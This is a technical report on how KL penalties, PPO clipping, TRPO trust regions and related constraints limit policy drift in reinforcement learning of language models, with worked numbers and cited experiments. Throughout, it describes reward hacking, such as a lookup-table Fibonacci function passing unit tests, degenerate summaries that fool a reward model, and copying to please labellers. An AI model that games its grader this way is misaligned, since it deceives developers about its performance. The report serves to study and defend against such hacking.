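# KL penalties and hard caps on policy change as defences against reward hacking

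## What are a KL penalty and a hard cap meant to prevent?

A KL penalty and a hard cap both limit how far reinforcement learning can move a language model from an earlier version of itself. Developers use reinforcement learning late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, to push it towards responses that an automatic grader scores highly. No grader measures exactly what the developers want, and long training against one can produce bad responses that score well. The penalty lowers the score in proportion to the distance the model has moved. The cap sets a maximum distance that the model may not exceed, however high the score beyond it. Developers usually measure this distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

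### Training by policy gradients

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term that reinforcement learning uses for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of a whole response. *Policy-gradient* methods change these probabilities in rounds:

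1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The grader gives each response a number.
3. The training program subtracts an average from each number, for instance the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative one less probable.

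Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the other three, which is 1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. The update therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the right answer and less strongly away from each wrong one. If all four answers had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the round would change nothing.

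Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, puts the last step in one line:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the policy's probability for the response, A is the advantage, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The response's quality affects the update only through A. If a worthless response gets a high A, the update reinforces it just as it would a good one.

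The rest of this report refers to two earlier copies of the model. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy, usually from just before reinforcement learning starts. The *previous policy* is the recent copy that generated the current batch of responses. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before updating the previous policy, so from the second step onwards the model learns from responses that a slightly different version generated.

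### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training maximises a number called the *proxy reward*. For qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, this number usually comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Training against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. If a program can check the answer, developers need neither, and the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Lambert's two examples of such checks are a script that extracts the final number from a response and compares it with 77, the sum of the primes below 20, and a set of unit tests that run a submitted Fibonacci function on three inputs.

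The *true reward* is what the designers want. Nobody can compute it during training, so designers train on a proxy instead. Experimenters estimate the true reward with something better than the proxy, such as a stronger reward model, a stronger judge or a correct answer key. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

The Fibonacci tests check only that the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that looked up those three values would pass. Lambert considers models robust to this kind of over-optimisation in verifiable domains. That is easy to believe for a sum with one right answer, but for code it depends on whether the tests catch wrong solutions.

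The best-known illustration is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and then trained the summariser against the reward model, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. Moderate training worked very well. OpenAI reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed one about nine times its size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

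The team then varied the strength of the penalty to test how far they could optimise against the reward model before the summaries got worse. As the policy moved further from its starting point, labellers at first liked its summaries more and then less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One post was from a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. Before reinforcement learning, the model summarised it adequately, apart from the word "gymnaste". After moderate training, it wrote "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time" and asked whether it was too late, given that he lived in San Jose. After heavy training, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with an obscene demand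 for a change of policy.

Those models were tiny by present standards, and the gibberish doesn't show what a hack looks like in 2026. A milder effect in the same project is harder to classify. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the greatest length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, but 65% when OpenAI controlled for length. Whether those five points count as quality or exploitation depends on how the true reward is defined.

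### KL divergence

To restrain a policy's movement, developers need a number for it. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. Write p for the trained policy and q for the policy it started from. Draw a response from p, divide its probability under p by its probability under q, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

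The sum runs over all possible responses y and is measured in *nats*. There are too many possible responses to compute it exactly, so the training program estimates the average from the responses it has already sampled.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, an honest answer and a hack. The reference policy hacks 10% of the time and the trained policy 50% of the time. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

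The honest answer contributes a negative term because it has become rarer. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree everywhere. Swapping the two policies, so that the average is over the reference policy's samples, gives a different value, 0.368 nats.

If the trained policy hacked every time, the divergence would be ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3 nats. If the reference policy had hacked only once in a million responses, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. So the measure depends on how rare a behaviour was under the reference policy, not on whether the behaviour is good. The three gymnastics summaries came from policies at 0, 9 and 260 nats from the reference. At 260 nats, a typical summary is about 10^113 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy.

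### Why staying close might help

Keeping the policy near the reference policy is meant to keep its responses similar to those on which the reward model can be trusted. A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses. OpenAI describes its summarization reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", fitted to a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. The model performed well on summaries of that kind, but nothing in the data ties its scores to human opinion on very different ones, where its errors can be large in either direction. Policy-gradient training samples many responses and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, including those that scored high by mistake. It reinforces fewer such mistakes if the policy keeps writing text similar to what was used to fit and check the reward model.

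The argument is weaker for a programmatic check, because a unit test does not lose accuracy when the style of the code changes. Still, whoever wrote the tests presumably had ordinary attempts in mind, not a lookup table for three inputs. If the reference policy almost never writes such a table, a restraint on divergence makes the hack hard to reach. If it already writes one in 10% of responses, a divergence of 2.3 nats is enough to raise that to 100%, so the restraint gives little protection unless it is tight.

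*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the KL penalty a second purpose besides mitigating reward hacking, which is to preserve what the model already knew. The paper also notes that some good policies lie far from the reference policy, so limiting the distance from it excludes them along with the bad ones.

### A price or a limit, from the start or from the last update

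To limit how far a policy changes, developers choose whether to penalize the change or cap it, and whether to measure it from the reference policy or from the previous policy.

| Distance measured from | A price on distance | A limit on distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** (all change since training began) | The KL penalty of RLHF | Total-drift cap |
| **Previous policy** (the size of one update) | The penalty variant of PPO | Per-update cap: TRPO's constraint and, loosely, PPO's clipping |

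OpenAI used the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for the summaries, and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is its predecessor. In work on language models, an unqualified "KL penalty" nearly always means a penalty on distance from the reference policy. PPO's penalty variant has the same form but penalises distance from the previous policy. It also averages over the previous policy's samples, which reverses the order of the two policies in the formula.

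Clipping fits its cell in the table only loosely. It removes the incentive to push a *probability ratio* (a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the previous one) outside a set interval, but the ratio can still end up there. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping's gradient is identical to that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. For distance from the previous policy, then, the distinction between a penalty and a cap is less sharp than it looks in the table.

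The difference between the two starting points is much larger, and people blur it most often. Per-update caps were designed to keep optimisation stable, not to defend against reward hacking. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) set out to guarantee that no update would make the policy worse, as measured by the reward function the problem supplies. If that reward is a faulty proxy, the guarantee applies to the proxy, and a policy whose proxy reward rises steadily as it learns a hack still satisfies it.

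Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO for a similar reason. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, they wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch, but found that doing so without a restraint often led to "destructively large policy updates". They compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, 0.82 for the best clipped version and 0.74 for the best penalised version. These are large effects on stability, but the simulator's reward was both the training signal and the final measure, so the experiment could not have detected reward hacking.

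A cap on each update also allows large changes to build up over many updates. If the probability of a hacked response can grow by at most a fifth of its current value in each update, a hack that starts at 1% can reach 95% after 25 updates without exceeding the cap. A cap on total distance from the reference policy would stop that growth at whatever limit the developers had set.

Many training recipes combine a KL penalty towards the reference policy, to guard against reward hacking, with clipping around the previous policy, for stability. He et al. argue that these two constraints increasingly conflict during training, because the policy has to stay close to two models that are moving apart. In their test on a helpfulness task, two variants of PPO that penalised both distances in a single term won 58.5% and 60.4% of comparisons against standard PPO, as judged by a larger language model.

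In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes for reasoning use no KL penalty to a reference policy, and that the penalty is disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. The recipe for GLM-5, an open-weight model, removed it to speed up improvement. These agent recipes instead restrain drift from the policy that generated the samples, because that drift is the most common cause of training collapse over twenty or more turns of tool use. Lambert justifies relaxing the KL penalty on the grounds that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

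## How does a KL penalty act during training?

With a KL penalty, the training program maximises the average proxy reward minus a charge for distance from the reference policy:

J(π) = average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, r is the proxy reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy that has moved 5 nats must average at least 0.5 more reward per response than the reference policy, or it will score lower on the objective.

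Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on this objective and gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and keeps the responses varied. In their story-continuation tasks, labellers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They rescaled the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses. Some fixed scale is necessary because doubling every reward has exactly the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

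### The optimum

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the policy could take any set of probabilities that adds up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, finds the best set with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint (here, that the probabilities add up to 1). At the maximum, every response y satisfies

r(y) − β × ( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

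Since λ and β are the same for every response, the log ratio must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimal policy:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the optimal policy, a response's probability is therefore its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by Z. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy. If one response's reward is higher than another's by Δ, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β).

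If a prompt again has only an honest answer and a hack, and the faulty proxy scores the hack 1 and the honest answer 0, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's odds of hacking are exp(10), or about 22,000, times the reference policy's. If the reference policy hacks 10% of the time, the optimal policy hacks 99.96% of the time. If the reference policy hacks once in a million responses, the optimal policy hacks 2.2% of the time, so the penalty prevents most of the hacking. But if the proxy scores that rare hack 2, the optimal policy hacks 99.8% of the time.

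The penalty therefore doesn't rule out any response that was possible under the reference policy, because the exponential factor is never zero. Language models usually give every token some probability, so this usually covers every response, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. A large enough reward can also outweigh any penalty. A response with reference probability p needs a reward advantage of roughly β × ln(1/p) to become as likely as all the alternatives together, which is 1.4 for the one-in-a-million hack. A program that awards 1 or 0 can't give a hack that large an advantage, but a reward model usually has no maximum score, so a large enough error in it can.

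Amplifying behaviour that is already common incurs little KL penalty. In the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 already copied from the source some of the time before reinforcement learning. After training with a fixed β, the models copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles (β = 0.1) and 71% of the time on Reddit posts (β = 0.03). Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which was not the notion of quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

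Lambert substitutes the formula for π_opt back into the objective and finds that J(π) equals a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π_opt), so maximising the penalised reward is the same as moving the policy towards π_opt. Training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a small model with a known sentiment reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the trained policy still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. This matters a great deal when β is small, because the penalty then hardly restrains the optimum. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.005, the optimum can multiply a response's odds by 10^87, so a policy that stays near the reference policy at that setting probably does so because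 training ended early or moved slowly.

### One training step

The training program can't sum over all possible responses, so it charges each sampled response separately:

1. The policy writes a response, and the grader scores it.
2. The program runs the same tokens through the frozen reference policy and records the probability that each model gives to each token.
3. For each token, it subtracts the reference policy's log probability from the trained policy's. The difference is the token's log ratio.
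4. It multiplies the log ratios by β and subtracts them from the reward.
5. It computes advantages from these reduced rewards and updates the weights as usual.

A four-token response might look like this:

| Token | Trained policy's probability | Reference policy's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |

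The log ratios add up to 2.20. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.11, so a correct answer gets a reward of 0.89 instead of 1. The third token slightly reduces the penalty because the trained policy makes it less likely than the reference policy did. The sum of the log ratios can be negative for a single response, but its average over the trained policy's responses cannot.

The KL penalty can change the policy even when the grader gives every answer the same score, as when all four answers to a problem are correct. Suppose the log ratios add up to 6 for one of these answers and 2 for each of the other three. At β = 0.05, their rewards after the penalty are 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the first answer gets an advantage of −0.2 and the others get 0.07 each. The update moves the policy back towards the reference policy. The grader's reward and the penalty balance when the reward minus the penalty is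 the same for every response, which is the condition that defines π_opt.

The total KL penalty for a response affects the update to every token in it, which is appropriate because an early token can lead to text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows how the update depends on which divergence the program differentiates. Each token's weight includes the log ratios of all later tokens if the program differentiates the divergence of the whole response, but only the token's own log ratio if it differentiates the divergence one token at a time.

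### In the reward or in the loss

The step above puts the penalty in the reward, as is usual in RLHF with PPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, puts it in the loss, the quantity that the training program minimises using automatic differentiation. The reward then contains only the grader's score, and the program adds β times an estimate of the divergence to the loss.

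Putting the penalty in the reward generally gives a different gradient from putting it in the loss. KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each response and how often each response appears. With the penalty in the reward, the program treats the KL estimate as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the change in how often responses appear. With the penalty in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate for responses it has already drawn, so the gradient captures only the change in the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the resulting errors in several open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO.

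How much goes wrong depends on the formula for the estimate. Three are in common use, and John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, compared them in a blog post. Write δ for the response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy:

- k1 = −ln δ
- k2 = ½ (ln δ)²
- k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

Suppose once more that the reference policy hacks 10% of the time and the trained policy 50%, for a true divergence of 0.51 nats.

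| Estimate | Honest answer (δ = 1.8) | Hack (δ = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Unlike k2, k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, meaning they are right on average. k3 also varies less from sample to sample than k1 when the two policies are close. GRPO's designers justified their choice of k3 by citing Schulman's claim that it is unbiased. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this was the wrong test, because training uses the estimate's gradient and never its value, and a good estimate can have a useless gradient.

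k1 is the clearest case. In the reward it is correct, because the true gradient weights each response by its log ratio, and k1 is the log ratio. In the loss it does nothing. The reference policy's probability is a constant, so it drops out when the program differentiates, and what remains averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A developer who made this mistake would still see an accurate KL curve on the training dashboard while the penalty added only noise.

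The k2 estimator overestimates the divergence in the example above, but its derivative is the log ratio times the gradient of the log probability. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the same average gradient as using k1 in the reward.

k3 in the loss weights each response by 1 − δ instead of by its log ratio. For the hack above the weight is 0.8 where it should be 1.61. It can never exceed 1, however rare the response was under the reference policy, whereas the correct weight for a one-in-a-million hack that now appears half the time is 13. In the other direction the weight is too strong: a response that has become much rarer than it was under the reference policy can produce a huge update.

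Tang and Munos found that this gradient minimises the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Combined with a reward, this divergence has a different optimal policy, β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the one-in-a-million hack with a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy hacks 90% of the time, against 2.2% under the intended penalty. The swapped divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never include the hack, so it penalises abandoning the honest answer but barely penalises adopting the hack. This calculation treats a response as a single choice, whereas GRPO applies k3 token by token. Tang and Munos show that the result is then not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, so the 90% figure indicates the direction of the error but doesn't predict how often a real run would hack.

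k3 in the reward is worse. The third formula is never negative, so it charges for responses that have become rarer as well as for those that have become more common. If the honest answer falls from 90% to 1%, k3 charges it 84 nats' worth of penalty, where the correct rule would credit it with 4.5. The charge makes the honest answer rarer still, which raises the charge.

Even the correct combinations have two complications. Liu and colleagues' proof for k2 treats the whole response as one action, but training code commonly applies k2 token by token. In the loss, k2 then leaves out each token's effect on later ones and gives only part of the gradient. The proofs also assume that the current policy wrote the samples, which is no longer true once the program takes several gradient steps on a batch. A term in the loss then needs its own correction by the probability ratio, which Liu and colleagues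 say implementations usually omit. PPO applies its ratio and clipping to a penalty in the reward along with everything else.

### What the choice changed in experiments

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, using a program to check the final answers. They tested the k1 and k3 estimators in both placements, at four values of β from 0.05 to 1. They made one update per batch, so the samples always came from the current policy.

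| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Like no penalty, or unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | That of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. With four updates per batch instead of one, every Qwen run with this penalty collapsed. Where training stayed stable, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Liu and colleagues also found that, in a smaller maths model, training curves with k1 in the loss were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty, even at β = 0.5.

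Both stable combinations improved on the starting models, but k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen correctly answered 64.0% of a standard set of 500 maths problems with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. Qwen's average relative gain from using k1 was 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training data. Llama's gains were 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but only the Qwen results support the claim that it helps generalisation in particular.

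Tang and Munos found much less difference in a similar setting. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same maths problems at β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves of reward against divergence. They argue that a divergence and its swapped version are nearly equal while the policies are close, so the error only matters once the policies are far apart. To test policies that are far apart, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one purely by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient worked, but k3 in the loss made little progress. These results and those of Shah and colleagues can both be right, because Shah and colleagues compared runs at equal β. At the same β, k3 in the loss restrains the policy differently, so some of the gap in their accuracy figures may come from the strength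 of the restraint.

Liu and colleagues compared k2 with k3, both in the loss, and found that k2 kept the policy closer to the reference policy and made rewards and response lengths fluctuate less. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that, of the three estimates in the loss, only k2 gave stable training for diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The penalty in that work compares whole responses, and k3 contains δ itself while k2 contains only its logarithm, so moderate differences per token can compound into a very large value of k3. This probably explains why k3 was unstable there but stable in the token-by-token runs of Shah and colleagues.

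The penalty's form also mattered when samples came from older weights, as they often do in large training runs that generate responses on separate machines. When Shah and colleagues let these weights fall up to ten updates behind, training without a penalty became unstable. At β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable, and k1 in the reward again gave the higher accuracy. None of the four combinations has an exactly correct gradient under those conditions, so the theory doesn't explain this ranking.

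All of the maths runs used a check against the right answer as the proxy reward, so they measured stability and accuracy and left little room for reward hacking. They therefore don't show how much protection GRPO's default penalty gives against a faulty reward model. Developers who use it for that purpose may also have in mind the optimum of a different penalty from the one GRPO in effect applies.

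### The adaptive controller

Even a correctly implemented penalty leaves the developers unsure how far the policy will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they fixed the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, held between −0.2 and 0.2

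new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The penalty coefficient β rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. With a target of 6 nats and a measured 6.6, the relative error e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a measured 9 nats the relative error is 0.5, but the rule caps e at 0.2, so β rises by 2%, as it would at 60 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and at 10 for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens.

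Lambert traces the idea to the penalty variant of PPO, which doubled or halved its penalty coefficient, β, to keep each new policy's distance from the previous one near a target. He reports that developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small fixed β, such as 0.05 in the open-source library open-instruct.

The controller combines features of a penalty and a cap. As with a cap, developers choose a target distance and don't need to guess the β that produces it. But the controller only adjusts the penalty, so an update can still take the policy past the target. Because β changes by at most 2% at a time, doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The controller can also make an overshoot more likely. The divergence is zero at the start of training, so the controller lowers β at the fastest allowed rate until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. By then, β may be too low to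 hold the policy there. If training then leads to a hack with a large reward, the policy can move a long way before β rises enough to restrain it.

Unlike a cap, the target also affects training when the policy's divergence is below it. The controller weakens the KL penalty whenever divergence is under the target, which encourages the policy to diverge all the way to the target even if the extra divergence produces only hacks.

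*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), a paper on training a model to write in several styles at once, used PPO with an adaptive β and searched over starting values between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers applied a hard limit only after training, when they discarded every run that had finished with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because in their experience larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking.

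## How are hard caps on policy change enforced?

Most hard caps act during training, because discarding a finished run that drifted too far wastes all of its training. The most common kind applies to each update. Some of these caps check the size of an update before accepting it, while others only remove the incentive to exceed the cap. Limiting total drift requires a separate mechanism.

### TRPO's constrained step

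For each update, TRPO looks for the policy that does best on the current batch while staying inside a *trust region* around the previous policy:

maximise the average of ρ × A, subject to average KL(π_prev ‖ π) ≤ δ

Here π_prev is the previous policy, A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability ratio between the new policy and the previous one. When a language model chooses a token, the *state* is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The limit δ is small, often 0.01 nats.

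A neural network has too many weights for an exact solution. Schulman and colleagues therefore treated the objective as a linear function of the change in the weights and the divergence as a quadratic one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the quadratic approximation as

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in the weights and F is a matrix that measures how strongly each such change alters the policy's probabilities. An update then has four steps:

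1. The program computes the gradient g of the objective.
2. It finds the direction v = F⁻¹g, which gains the most reward per unit of divergence. A method called conjugate gradient does this without ever building F.
3. It multiplies v by √(2δ / vᵀFv), which brings the approximate divergence to exactly δ.
4. It measures the actual objective and the actual divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until the objective has improved and the divergence is within δ.

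Suppose the policy has a single weight, the log odds of hacking, and the previous policy hacks 10% of the time. The Fisher information F is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With the divergence limit δ set to 0.01 nats, the longest step is √(0.02 / 0.09) = 0.47, which raises the hacking rate to 15.1%. The actual divergence is 0.0113 nats, slightly over the limit, so the program tries a shorter step. Cutting the step by a fifth gives a hacking rate of 13.9% and a divergence of 0.007 nats, so the program accepts the update. Schulman and colleagues found that without this check on the actual divergence, TRPO occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy.

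TRPO comes closer to a true cap than the methods that followed it, because it rejects any step that exceeds its KL limit, δ. But the limit applies to the average KL divergence over states, as the definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows. With δ = 0.01, the policy could change by 1 nat in 1% of states if it stayed the same in all the others.

Schulman and colleagues explained in the PPO paper that the theory behind TRPO favours a penalty based on the maximum divergence over all states. They used a constraint for a practical reason: they could not find one value of β that worked well across problems, or even throughout a single problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* later justified the constraint on average divergence by using δ to derive a limit on how much performance can fall in one step.

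### PPO's clipping

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. For each sampled token, the program maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is within the interval and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token with an advantage of 1, the objective equals ρ until ρ reaches 1.2 and stays at 1.2 after that. Making the token more probable beyond that point does not raise the objective, so the gradient is zero. If other updates have pushed ρ down to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the full gradient raises the token's probability again.

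For a token with an advantage of −1, the objective is −ρ when ρ is above 0.8. Below 0.8, the objective stays at −0.8, so making the token even less likely doesn't increase it. If ρ has risen to 1.3, the full gradient pushes ρ down.

| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | Pushes ρ up | Pushes ρ up | No gradient |
| **Negative advantage** | No gradient | Pushes ρ down | Pushes ρ down |

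Clipping therefore blocks only updates that would take a ratio further out of the interval, and doesn't bring the ratio back. Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that the objective is flat beyond the boundary, so for a token with a positive advantage, a ratio of 5 scores the same as a ratio of 1.2. The KL penalty that Colletti and Holzinger found to be equivalent to clipping has the same weakness. Its coefficient is a step function that switches on at the boundary, and since the clipped gradient is zero there, the penalty must exactly cancel the push from the advantage. It would have to be stronger than that to return the ratio to the interval.

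Ratios can easily leave the interval despite clipping. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a batch, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large it is, and does almost nothing if developers take only one step per batch. On later steps, gradients from unclipped tokens can keep changing a clipped token's ratio, because all tokens' probabilities depend on the same weights.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that clipping also tests the wrong quantity. They measure the change in a whole distribution by its total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. This equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over the previous policy's samples, and clipping in effect estimates that average from a single sampled token. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved,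 but the ratio is 0.81 and the update passes. If a token rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, about 0.1% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks any further rise. The upper limit of 1.2 has no effect on a token that already had a probability above 0.83, because no probability can exceed 1.

In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how far TRPO and PPO move the policy. They trained robots on four movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with three random seeds per task and δ = 0.01 for TRPO. The table gives the divergence, in nats, from the previous policy.

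| Task | TRPO, mean | TRPO, maximum | PPO, mean | PPO, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.243 | 11.59 |
| Walker2d | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.119 | 0.621 |
| Ant | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.409 | 7.271 |
| Hopper | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.196 |

TRPO never exceeded its limit. PPO's average policy change was 6 to 80 times higher, and on HalfCheetah one iteration moved the policy by more than 11 nats. Part of the gap arose because PPO made ten passes over each batch while TRPO took one step. Sun and colleagues were also promoting their own method and did not tune PPO for each task. PPO would have moved the policy less with fewer passes or a lower learning rate, but the reduction would have come from those settings rather than from clipping.

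Their own method included an adaptive penalty like the one in PPO's penalty variant, with a target of 0.02 nats. It kept the maximum KL divergence below 0.05 nats on all four tasks, so a well-controlled penalty can restrain updates more tightly than clipping does. TRPO's precision made it slow, with each iteration taking about 30 seconds, compared with 4 for PPO.

### Replacements for clipping in language models

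TRPO's calculations are hard to scale to large language models, and PPO's clipping works poorly for these models because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. Three recent methods require little computation, as PPO does, but their limits on policy change are closer to a true trust region.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. At each position in a response, the program compares the new policy's distribution over the next token with the previous policy's. If the divergence is within a limit, the program leaves the new distribution alone. If not, the program replaces it with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit, which lies between the two:

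ln π_proj = ( η ln π_prev + ln π_new ) / (η + 1) + constant

The program finds η, the weight on the previous policy, with a one-dimensional search. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the previous policy gave one of them a probability of 10% while the new policy gives it 50%. The divergence is then 0.51 nats. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the projection would lower that token's probability to 21%.

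The projected distribution replaces the network's own output in the training objective. The program differentiates through the projection, so a token beyond the limit still contributes a gradient, unlike a clipped token. To save memory, the program stores at most 64 of the vocabulary's about 152,000 tokens at each position. Five to ten of those stored usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

The projected distribution satisfies the limit exactly, apart from a small error due to the missing tokens. The network's raw output can still exceed the limit, so Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the output towards the projection. Both the next batch of responses and the finished model's answers come from this raw output, which only the penalty constrains.

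When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, it solved 69.1% of held-out problems with the projection and 64.0% with clipping. With GSPO, a variant that clips the ratio of a whole response, training with clipping diverged and the final model solved none of the problems, while the model trained with the projection solved 70.6%. The projection typically gained 3 to 10 percentage points on maths across algorithms, and 7 to 18 on programming tasks across model sizes. It altered about as many tokens as clipping did, so the gains didn't come simply from restraining more tokens. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

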